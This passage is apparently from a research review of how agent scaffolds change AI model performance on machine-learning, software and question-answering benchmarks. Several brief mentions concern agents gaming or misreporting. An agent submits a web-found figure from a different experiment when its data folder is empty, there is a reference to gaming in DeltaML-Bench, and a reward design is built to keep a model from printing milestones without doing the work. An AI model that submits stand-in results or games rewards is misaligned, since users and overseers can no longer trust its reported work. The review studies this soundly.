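| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (7) | 82.1% (7) | Claude Code: 89.7% (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (0) | 82.1% (7) | Claude Code: 92.3% (3) |

With GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, solved 17 more tasks than CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for this benchmark. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 failed at most three tasks in each of seven other Codex CLI configurations, which differed in reasoning effort and number of subagents.

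CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes, so lack of time can't explain its poor result with GPT-5.4. But it was allowed only one retry and the others were allowed three, which may account for part of the gap. With that reservation, most of GPT-5.4's 19 failures in CORE-Agent meet the definition of scaffold-caused. Codex CLI solved 17 of those tasks at the same reasoning effort, and at least one other scaffold solved each of the remaining two.

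However, Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, so replacing the model would have fixed the same 19 failures as replacing the scaffold. The test shows which failures a different scaffold would prevent, but not that the scaffold alone caused them.

One task shows how the scaffold and the model can both contribute to a failure. It asks for the AUC of a PyTorch classifier, and in both CORE-Agent runs the scaffold's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 found its input folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 deleted the broken links, made new ones and got the right answer.

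### What went wrong in 56 failures

Nadgir and colleagues sorted all 56 failures from ten runs of the benchmark by cause. The ten runs were the nine in the table above and a second Codex CLI run with GPT-5.4 at high effort. They used GPT-5.5 to label the logs through Docent, a tool that lets language models search records of agent behaviour.

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
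|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Time ran out during repeated repairs | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Could not install required software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Time ran out on a slow program | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
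| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |
| Attempts | 78 | 78 | 117 | 117 | 390 |

OpenCode's failures mostly involved installing software or running out of time, while over half of CORE-Agent's were wrong calculations. But 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from runs with GPT-5.4, so they may reflect that pairing more than the scaffold itself.

Outside CORE-Agent, 14 of the 30 failures were timeouts under the 45-minute limit. In one, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had calculated the right answer to the PyTorch task but ran out of time before submitting it. Opus 4.6 had more than six times as long per task in CORE-Agent, where it scored perfectly, so its lead there may be due as much to the extra time as to the scaffold.

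Judging by the run logs, GPT-5.4 may have scored low in CORE-Agent because agents there were less likely than in Codex CLI to repair a paper's code when it failed to run, and more likely to abandon it and write their own version. Repairs led to a correct answer in 95.2% of 269 cases, and rewrites in 67.8% of 59. Agents chose repairs 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent.

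Agents may rewrite code when it is harder to repair. To allow for this, Nadgir and colleagues looked only at the 26 tasks where some agents repaired the code and others rewrote it, and found almost the same difference (96% against 68%). This comparison largely removes the effect of task difficulty but not the effect of differences between the agents, since those that tended to rewrite may also have been worse in other ways.

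CORE-Agent also led models to read answers off figures instead of the program's text output. GPT-5.4 did so in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex CLI runs. Answers read off figures were right 93% of the time when the code had run properly, but only 47% of the time when the agent had abandoned the original code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's deficit to such fallbacks.

Reading figures can't fully explain GPT-5.4's failures in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 read figures in 62% of its CORE-Agent runs, more often than GPT-5.4, but failed only seven tasks. Opus 4.6 read them in 31% of its runs and failed none. Reading figures seems to do little harm if the model gets the code running first, which GPT-5.4 apparently did less often in CORE-Agent.

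Part of the reason may be that CORE-Agent let runs end too soon. In a task about heart measurements, GPT-5.4 stopped after eight messages in CORE-Agent. It had missed a script one folder further down and taken its answer from an unrelated document. Nadgir and colleagues report that CORE-Agent's output format triggered the early ending. In Codex CLI, the same model worked through several file permission problems and succeeded after 56 messages. Early stopping also lowered some scores in *DeltaML-Bench*, so the problem is not limited to tasks with fixed answers.

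A model can perform very differently in two versions of the same scaffold. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130. In version 0.130, the model issued about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. Anyone trying to reproduce a Codex result therefore needs to know the version number.

### How many failures another scaffold would have prevented

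The published accuracies allow a rough estimate, which Nadgir and colleagues do not make. Suppose each model had failed in every run only as often as it did in its best scaffold, with GPT-5.4's medium-effort and high-effort runs treated separately.

| Model | Actual failures | Failures at the best scaffold's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 6 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
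| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 56 | 18 | 38 |

On this estimate, a better choice of scaffold would have prevented 38 of the 56 failures, or about two thirds. That is probably too high, because a scaffold may have had the fewest failures in a single run by chance. If Opus 4.6 would normally fail three tasks in CORE-Agent, which is well within the 95% interval for its perfect score, the estimate drops to 29, or about half. The estimate also counts the effects of different time limits and retries as effects of the scaffold. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent accounts for 17 of the 38 failures, so the share could be much smaller with other models and scaffolds.

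### Picking the best scaffold for each task

Nadgir and colleagues also argue that different scaffolds let a model solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task with at least one scaffold, but no single scaffold scored above 89.7%. CORE-Agent and OpenCode both scored 82.1% with this model, but their results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

Chance could produce the same figures. The following calculation is not in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* and uses only its published accuracies. Assume that all tasks are equally hard for Opus 4.5 and that success in one scaffold is independent of success in another. The expected share of tasks solved by at least one of the three scaffolds is then

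$$1-(1-0.897)(1-0.821)^2\approx 0.997$$

With 39 tasks, there is an 88% chance that every task gets at least one success. Two scaffolds that each solve 82.1% of tasks would disagree on

$$2\times 0.821\times(1-0.821)\approx 0.29$$

or 29% of them, which is 11 or 12 tasks. Both the perfect combined score and the 31% disagreement are therefore about what one would expect if no scaffold suited any task better than another.

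Real tasks are not equally hard, however, and unequal difficulty reduces the disagreement that chance can explain. If both scaffolds have the same chance *p* of solving any given task, but *p* varies from task to task with mean $\bar p$, the expected disagreement is

$$2\left[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\text{Var}(p)\right]$$

Suppose Opus 4.5 always solves 26 of the tasks, and CORE-Agent and OpenCode each have a 46% chance of solving each of the other 13. Both would still average 82.1%, but they would disagree by chance on only six or seven tasks. The three scaffolds together would solve about 97% on average. Twelve disagreements would then be good evidence that the scaffolds suit different tasks.

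The published results aren't enough to tell which description is closer to the truth, and the counts are also uncertain. The same study reports 12 tasks on which at least two of Opus 4.5's three scaffolds got different results. But if CORE-Agent and OpenCode alone differ on 12 tasks, the accuracies imply a total of at least 13 for all three scaffolds. If the total is 12, CORE-Agent and OpenCode differ on at most 10 tasks, or 26%.

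Running one scaffold several times would settle the question. If three runs of OpenCode with Opus 4.5 also solved nearly every task between them, and any two of those runs had different outcomes on about 12 tasks, variation between runs would be enough to explain the results. If repeated runs failed on the same tasks each time, the case for choosing a scaffold by task would be strong. Nadgir and colleagues repeated runs five times, but only with OpenAI models in Codex CLI.

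None of this weakens the result for GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent. Two equally good scaffolds can solve different tasks by chance, but it is very unlikely that one would solve 20 tasks and the other 37.

### Five scaffolds with GPT-4o

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about software engineering in *ReCreate*. They compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, where the agent has to fix a reported fault in a real codebase. The best scaffold fixed 147 issues, and the other four fixed between 102 and 119 each. At least one scaffold fixed 184 of the issues, and all five fixed 52. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model was capable of fixing the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed but another fixed, and that the scaffold prevented it from doing so.

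The assumption that all issues are equally difficult clearly fails here. It predicts that about 275 issues would be fixed by at least one scaffold and only about three by all five. The scaffolds' successes overlap much more than that, so some issues must be far easier than others.

But chance and unequal difficulty together can still explain the results. In a hypothetical case, all five scaffolds always fix 47 of the issues and never fix 113. On each of the remaining 140, the best scaffold has a 71.4% chance of success and each of the others has a 45% chance. The table compares the results expected in this case with the published ones.

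| Issues fixed | Published | If all issues were equally hard | With easy, middling and impossible issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the best scaffold | 147 | 147 | 147 |
| By each of the others | 102 to 119 | 110 | 110 |
| By at least one | 184 | 275 | 183 |
| By all five | 52 | 3 | 51 |

The last column has four adjustable numbers chosen to match four results, so the close fit shows only that the description is consistent with the published counts. If it were right, running the best scaffold five times would fix about 187 issues, as many as the five different scaffolds together, and the 37 missed issues would be chance failures of the best scaffold. Its lead over the other four would still be real, because a gap of at least 28 issues is too large to be luck.

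### Changing the scaffold to test a diagnosis

A log can suggest why an agent failed, and the obvious check is to change the scaffold accordingly and rerun the agent. Hao and colleagues built a system that automates this. One model attempts a small set of tasks. A second model reads the logs, files and test results, then edits the first model's instructions, tools and stored notes. It combines edits from several tasks and drops those that would help with only one.

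In software tasks, for example, the logs showed agents committing their changes to version control too early, which left an empty file to submit. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%. In data science tasks, agents often judged their models by accuracy on the training data, which suggested adding a rule that they must hold out validation data. GPT-4o and its successors can do this, but an agent may not do it consistently unless the scaffold includes the instruction.

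On a set of machine learning tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 42.9 with the rewritten scaffold, 34.3 to 36.3 with three human-designed scaffolds, and 41.7 with the best rival automatic method. These tasks were not among the roughly 20 used to rewrite the scaffold, so the gain is better evidence that the scaffold causes failures than a count of issues that only some scaffolds fixed.

However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the edits. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the resulting scaffolds did no better in most fields than those designed by people. A stronger model can write its knowledge into a weaker model's instructions, so some of the failures that a new scaffold fixes may have happened because the weaker model lacked that knowledge. These failures still count as scaffold-caused under the definition above, but a developer without a stronger model might not be able to fix them.

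### Research questions that good engineering did not answer

The failures above mostly concern running code, finding data and submitting an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied an agent that could do all three. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to review its work as they would a conference submission.

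The first question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The second was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new, unlabelled data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days with $3,000 for model calls and a separate GPU budget.

The scaffold was OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that works with models from different vendors. It gave the model a virtual machine, web access, subagents, a research log and a way to check its remaining time and money. A separate subagent reviewed drafts using a conference review form, and the model could consult outside AI reviewing tools.

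The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw. Kirgis and colleagues patched it, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. They found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, in contrast to the gaming in *DeltaML-Bench*.

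The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions the experiments didn't support, little original contribution and writing that was very hard to follow. The agent working on the alarm, for instance, ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the model's internal signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that no such method exists.

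### Whether another scaffold would have helped

The logs contain some evidence against blaming the scaffold. The review subagent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they could have started again with a fresh subagent and both had more than half of their budget for model calls left at the end. The scaffold supplied the criticism and the means to act on it, but the model didn't use them well.

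A stricter scaffold might have done better, though. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to spend 48 hours exploring before they began to write, but let a subagent waive the rule. The agent studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Nobody tested a scaffold that enforced the full 48 hours or forced a new approach after several rejections.

The OpenClaw bug may also have done some harm. It forced the session to restart 14 times in the run on tabular data and five times in the other, and the agent lost accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because both runs failed in similar ways. The run with more restarts scored lower, but the runs had different questions and reviewers, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the restarts mattered.

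To check whether OpenClaw was responsible, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left, and gave it a new review of its paper. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed no new method, although this time it found a dataset with real changes over time or setting. Kirgis and colleagues identified these faults by examining the run themselves, without a score from the original authors.

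This makes a fault specific to OpenClaw less likely, but the model changed along with the scaffold, so it is not a matched comparison. The agents also mismanaged their budgets in opposite ways. Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. A scaffold that rationed spending might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol without helping Opus 4.8.

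By the definition above, the two rejections are neither scaffold-caused nor clearly persistent, because Opus 4.8 has been tried on these questions with only one scaffold and did not succeed. The agents in ResearchGym remained unreliable in vendors' scaffolds, but those scaffolds ran different models.

Two cases show that an agent can complete the engineering and still produce poor research, but they are far too few to estimate how often this happens. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of such experiments. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They have released the reviews so others can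 judge them, and plan further tests with more papers, newer models and better scaffolds.

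## Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

A stronger model may gain less from its scaffold because it can do more without one, or it may gain more because it uses the scaffold better. People often conflate three claims that can all be true: that elaborate scaffolds help less than they used to, that a basic coding environment still helps a lot, and that a poorly suited scaffold can still greatly reduce a strong model's performance. Few experiments on machine learning research test weak and strong models in the same scaffolds, so much of the evidence comes from software engineering and question answering.

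### Three measures of a gain

Suppose a model succeeds on a share *p* of tasks with a basic scaffold and a share *q* with a better one. The gain can be expressed in percentage points, as the share of the remaining failures that the better scaffold removes, or as an odds ratio:

$$\text{points}=100\,(q-p),\qquad \text{failures removed}=\frac{q-p}{1-p},\qquad \text{odds ratio}=\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

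The table applies all three to two invented models.

| Model | Basic scaffold | Better scaffold | Points gained | Failures removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% | 3 |
| Stronger | 75% | 90% | 15 | 60% | 3 |

The stronger model gains ten points fewer because it starts closer to the maximum score. Even a perfect scaffold could add only 25 points. But the better scaffold removes a larger share of the stronger model's failures than of the weaker model's, and it multiplies both models' odds of success by the same factor, so it helps the stronger model at least as much by either measure.

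Those two measures can also disagree. A scaffold that halves the failures of a model with a 90% success rate raises it to 95%, an odds ratio of only 2.1. The gain in percentage points matters most when deciding whether a scaffold is worth installing, but all three measures are relevant to whether the model has learned to do what the scaffold used to do for it.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write scaffolds for two other models on four sets of questions about what people in a story believe or want, a task far from machine learning research. With the same five scaffold-writing models, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 48.8% to 75.0%, and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started much higher, rose from 76.1% to 87.1%. The weaker model thus gained 26 points and the stronger one 11. The gap between them was smaller in relative terms. The scaffolds removed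 51% of the weaker model's failures and 46% of the stronger model's, and the odds ratios were 3.1 and 2.1.

The difference came from the two question sets on which Gemini already scored 82% and 98%, where the scaffolds lowered its score slightly. On another set, Gemini and the weaker model both started near 50%, so they had equal room to improve, and both gained about 40 points. Fixed rules could answer many of the questions in that set, so the equal gain may come more from the rules than from the models.

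### Training as a substitute for elaborate scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models to work as coding agents has replaced much of what people used to build into scaffolds. Search trees, debugging operators and records of past attempts each made up for something a single model call could not do. A model that has learned to plan, run code, read the errors and try again can do much of this by itself. The researchers compare this to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the effect of training.

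Some support comes from a reversal since 2024. GPT-4o won more medals in AIDE, which searches over single model calls, than in OpenHands, where it used tools itself. GLM 5.2 did far better in the coding agent Malena than in MLEvolve, which searches as AIDE does. If access to tools were enough to make tree search unnecessary, GPT-4o should have done well in OpenHands too, which suggests that the models changed in some way that matters. However, the 2024 result may owe as much to OpenHands stopping early as to the model.

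The results for the 2026 models don't consistently fit the explanation either. It predicts that elaborate systems lose ground to a plain coding agent like Malena as models improve. That matches the result for the small Gemma 4 31B, which did better in MLEvolve than in Malena, but not the Kaggle results for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did better than GLM 5.2 on NatureBench's research tasks under every system tested, yet on the Kaggle tasks Arbor, AiScientist and MLEvolve were all closer to Malena with Kimi K3 than with GLM 5.2. Arbor, for example, trailed Malena by 16.7 medal points with GLM 5.2 but tied it with Kimi K3. On NatureBench, switching from GLM 5.2 to Kimi K3 brought AiScientist level with Malena but left MLEvolve further behind. Malena was developed with GLM 5.2, which could explain the narrower gaps on the Kaggle tasks even if the models' abilities played no part.

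Elaborate scaffolds might also seem to add less simply because they are now compared with stronger alternatives. Early experiments compared them with chat-style scaffolds or with agents that stopped early, while recent ones compare them with capable coding agents. Tree search could be as useful as ever to a model that only writes text, but few developers would now run a strong model that way. Separating the two explanations would require running old and new models in the full range of scaffolds, including those now rarely used.

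### A basic coding environment can add more to a better-trained model

Brilliantov and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4's previews barely gained from a coding session, while its final releases clearly gained. This is the closest thing to direct evidence about training. If the releases differ from the previews mainly in their training for tool use, that training allowed the model to benefit from a file system and a command line.

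The better-trained model gained more from the basic environment, so this scaffold gain grew with training. The result supports the part of the explanation about training. It doesn't show that a trained model no longer needs search trees and planners, which would require the final releases to gain less from such additions than the previews do.

The comparison is also weak because a final release can differ from a preview in many ways besides tool use. The model labels may be wrong too. In the published list of models, the file with a date in its name is the final release for the larger model, V4 Pro, but the preview for V4 Flash. An error in the list alone would not affect the comparison, but if the Flash results themselves are mislabeled, the Flash pair would count against the explanation.

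*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems. The model solved 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a basic environment of roughly 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in OpenHands, which adds file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session. The difference is four problems, so the extra features seem to have helped little, although the two runs may have used different reasoning settings.

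### Training a small model instead of scaffolding a large one

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) tested more directly whether training can replace a scaffold. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, on 12 Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. The model wrote a program, the system ran it, and the program's score on the task became the reward.

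Two problems arose because the actions were whole programs. Quick programs return their rewards sooner, so the model learns from them more often. If the model chooses a type of program with probability $\pi$ and each one takes time $\Delta t$, then a training period of length *T* yields about

$$n\approx\frac{\pi\,T}{\Delta t}$$

examples of that type. A one-minute program therefore supplies ten times as many examples as an equally likely ten-minute one. On a text classification task, the model drifted towards a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored worse than slower methods. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by the program's running time.

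The other problem was that a program that crashed on its last line earned the same reward as one that could not load the data. Yang and colleagues therefore had a separate copy of the model, which was not being trained, add print statements to each program to mark milestones such as loading the data or finishing training. The program earned a little credit for each milestone it reached. They did not use the model in training to add these statements because it could have learned to print the messages without doing the work.

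On nine of the 12 tasks, the trained model beat GPT-4o's best result across AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB. It also beat the untrained version of itself, run in AIDE, on all 12. On a leaf identification task, for example, the error fell from 0.884 to 0.124. For this small model, training on a task improved results far more than a good scaffold did.

However, the comparison with GPT-4o favored the trained model. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task, which took one to three days on eight GPUs. The reward came from the benchmark's own grader, so the model learned from feedback on the hidden test data. They then reported an oracle score, the best that the same grader gave to any of 128 programs, while AIDE chose its submission without seeing the test results. They also included only tasks on which the small model could already write a valid program.

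Some parts of a scaffold were still needed after training. In half of the training prompts, the model had to improve an earlier program rather than write a new one, a step similar to AIDE's improve operator. At the end, the system tried both approaches and kept the better result. This improved the final score on ten of the 12 tasks, by 8% on average, although some of the gain must come from having a second attempt.

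The experiment shows that a model can learn to do without a scaffold on a task it has practised many times. Commercial coding agents have to handle new tasks, and Yang and colleagues left generalisation to such tasks for future work.

### The same scaffolds with successive models

There is more evidence from software engineering, but much of it does not address whether gains shrink as models improve. Sghaier and colleagues compared 35 scaffold releases and found no significant improvement on SWE-bench, which suggests that developers have been adding features that do little for the benchmark score. Showing that gains shrink would require running the same releases with an older model and a newer one. The lack of an average improvement can also hide large changes between releases, such as the drop in GPT-5.1's accuracy that Nadgir and colleagues found between two versions of Codex CLI.

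The survey by Guo and colleagues covers several generations of models. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the best and worst open-source scaffolds is 20.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 in a row labelled "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5". These gaps are not directly comparable. The last row mixes two models, with its lowest score from Opus 4 and the other two from Opus 4.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also has six results while the later rows have three each, and a larger set of scaffolds will usually have a wider range.

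Comparing the same two scaffolds across models is a fairer check. The survey's figures allow this for two pairs of scaffolds. The gains in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark and scaffolds | Model | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Points gained | Failures removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: mini-SWE-agent, then SWE-agent with tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% | 1.5 |
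| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% | 1.4 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% | 1.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: Terminus 2, then Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% | 14.4 | 22% | 1.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 8.9 | 19% | 1.4 |

The gain falls on all three measures in both pairs, so the ceiling does not fully explain the fall. But measuring the gain in points exaggerates how much it falls. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the gain in points nearly halves, while the share of failures removed drops by about a fifth.

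These differences are small given the size of the benchmarks. If the SWE-bench runs were independent, the 4.8-point difference between the first and last gains would have a standard error of about 4 points. Guo and colleagues also warn that reasoning settings and the number of retries vary between the sources they collected. The two pairs are modest evidence that better models depend less on the choice between two reasonable scaffolds.

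### Strong models in badly fitting scaffolds

The pattern is different across the full range of scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents in this benchmark do command-line tasks, such as installing tools and repairing files, and developers submit their own results.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Points gained | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (Mini-SWE-Agent) | 49.6% (Codex CLI) | 15.7 | 24% |
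| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 | 51% |

The three newer models have gaps that are about as large as GPT-5's in points but much larger as a share of failures. Guo and colleagues found a median range of 13.6 points among the 20 models with at least three results.

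This is consistent with the shrinking gap between Terminus 2 and Codex CLI. A newer model can depend less on the choice between two old scaffolds while developers keep building new ones that raise the top score. Many of those developers tune their scaffolds to the benchmark, and the range for each model also depends on how many people submitted results for it. The table therefore shows how much a poor choice of scaffold can lower a score on this benchmark, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

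A developer's own coding agent is evidently not always a safe default for its models. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored lowest in their own developer's coding agent, and METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a basic loop. On CORE-Bench, however, GPT-5.4 did far better in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in a scaffold designed for the benchmark.

### Five models on GAIA

Before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered a prediction that frontier models would show smaller performance gaps between scaffolds than mid-tier models. Five models answered 139 questions from the two easier levels of GAIA, which often require web research or reading files. Each model answered each question three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, one role plans, another uses the tools, and a third decides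 whether the answer is good enough. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy on the harder of the two levels, excluding runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's API.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
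| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Starace rejected the prediction because Opus 4.7, the most capable Claude model in the test, had the largest gap between scaffolds. A regression on the log odds of success, which accounts for the ceiling on success rates, confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models. Moving from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater multiplied the odds of success by about 3.3 for Opus and Sonnet, 1.9 for Haiku, 1.5 for Gemini and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The size of the effect followed the model's developer more closely than its ability.

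But the ReAct scaffold also had different tools: a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and no text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, and that only the two planning scaffolds can be compared cleanly. The gap between those two is 26.2 points for Haiku and 1.3 for Opus. The weakest model was by far the most sensitive to the scaffold, as predicted. Much of Opus's 27.9-point gap may come from the tools.

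The fault in Anthropic's interface adds more uncertainty because it ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Opus's largest gap falls to 14.0 points if those runs count as failures and rises to about 31 if they would all have succeeded.

On the easier level, scaffold gains shrank as the Claude models improved, as predicted. The gap between the worst and best scaffolds was 25.0 points for Haiku, 13.4 for Sonnet and 2.9 for Opus. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best removed 33% of Haiku's failures, 39% of Sonnet's and only 15% of Opus's. Sonnet's smaller gain in points is therefore a ceiling effect, since it had fewer failures to remove, but Opus benefited less even as a share of its failures.

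Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, although the registered plan had it on. A model that reasons at length before acting may already plan without a separate planning step, so the planning scaffolds might add less in normal use.

The size of these gaps probably doesn't apply to machine learning research. An attempt at a GAIA question took two or three minutes on average and ended in one short answer, so the agent didn't have to manage a day-long budget or choose between trained models. The warning about tools still applies, because the scaffolds being compared often include different tools.

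### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest recent gap for a frontier model comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard scaffold and, on the same day, 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's context-management features. The Foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others.

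A gap of 37 points shows that the strongest models still depend on their scaffolds. Finding out whether that dependence is growing or shrinking would require testing an older model in the same two scaffolds.

Managing context also matters in machine learning research, where a run can last a day or more. The need may be less acute, though, because a research agent can save its code, data and notes as files and reread them later. When Brilliantov and colleagues capped GLM 5.2's context, its medal rate fell by an amount that could have been due to chance, but scheduled time reminders lowered the rate significantly. GPT-5's success rate in *DeltaML-Bench* also more than tripled with a change of scaffold. A poorly suited scaffold can therefore greatly reduce performance in machine learning research too, and the cause may be a minor detail such as a badly timed message.
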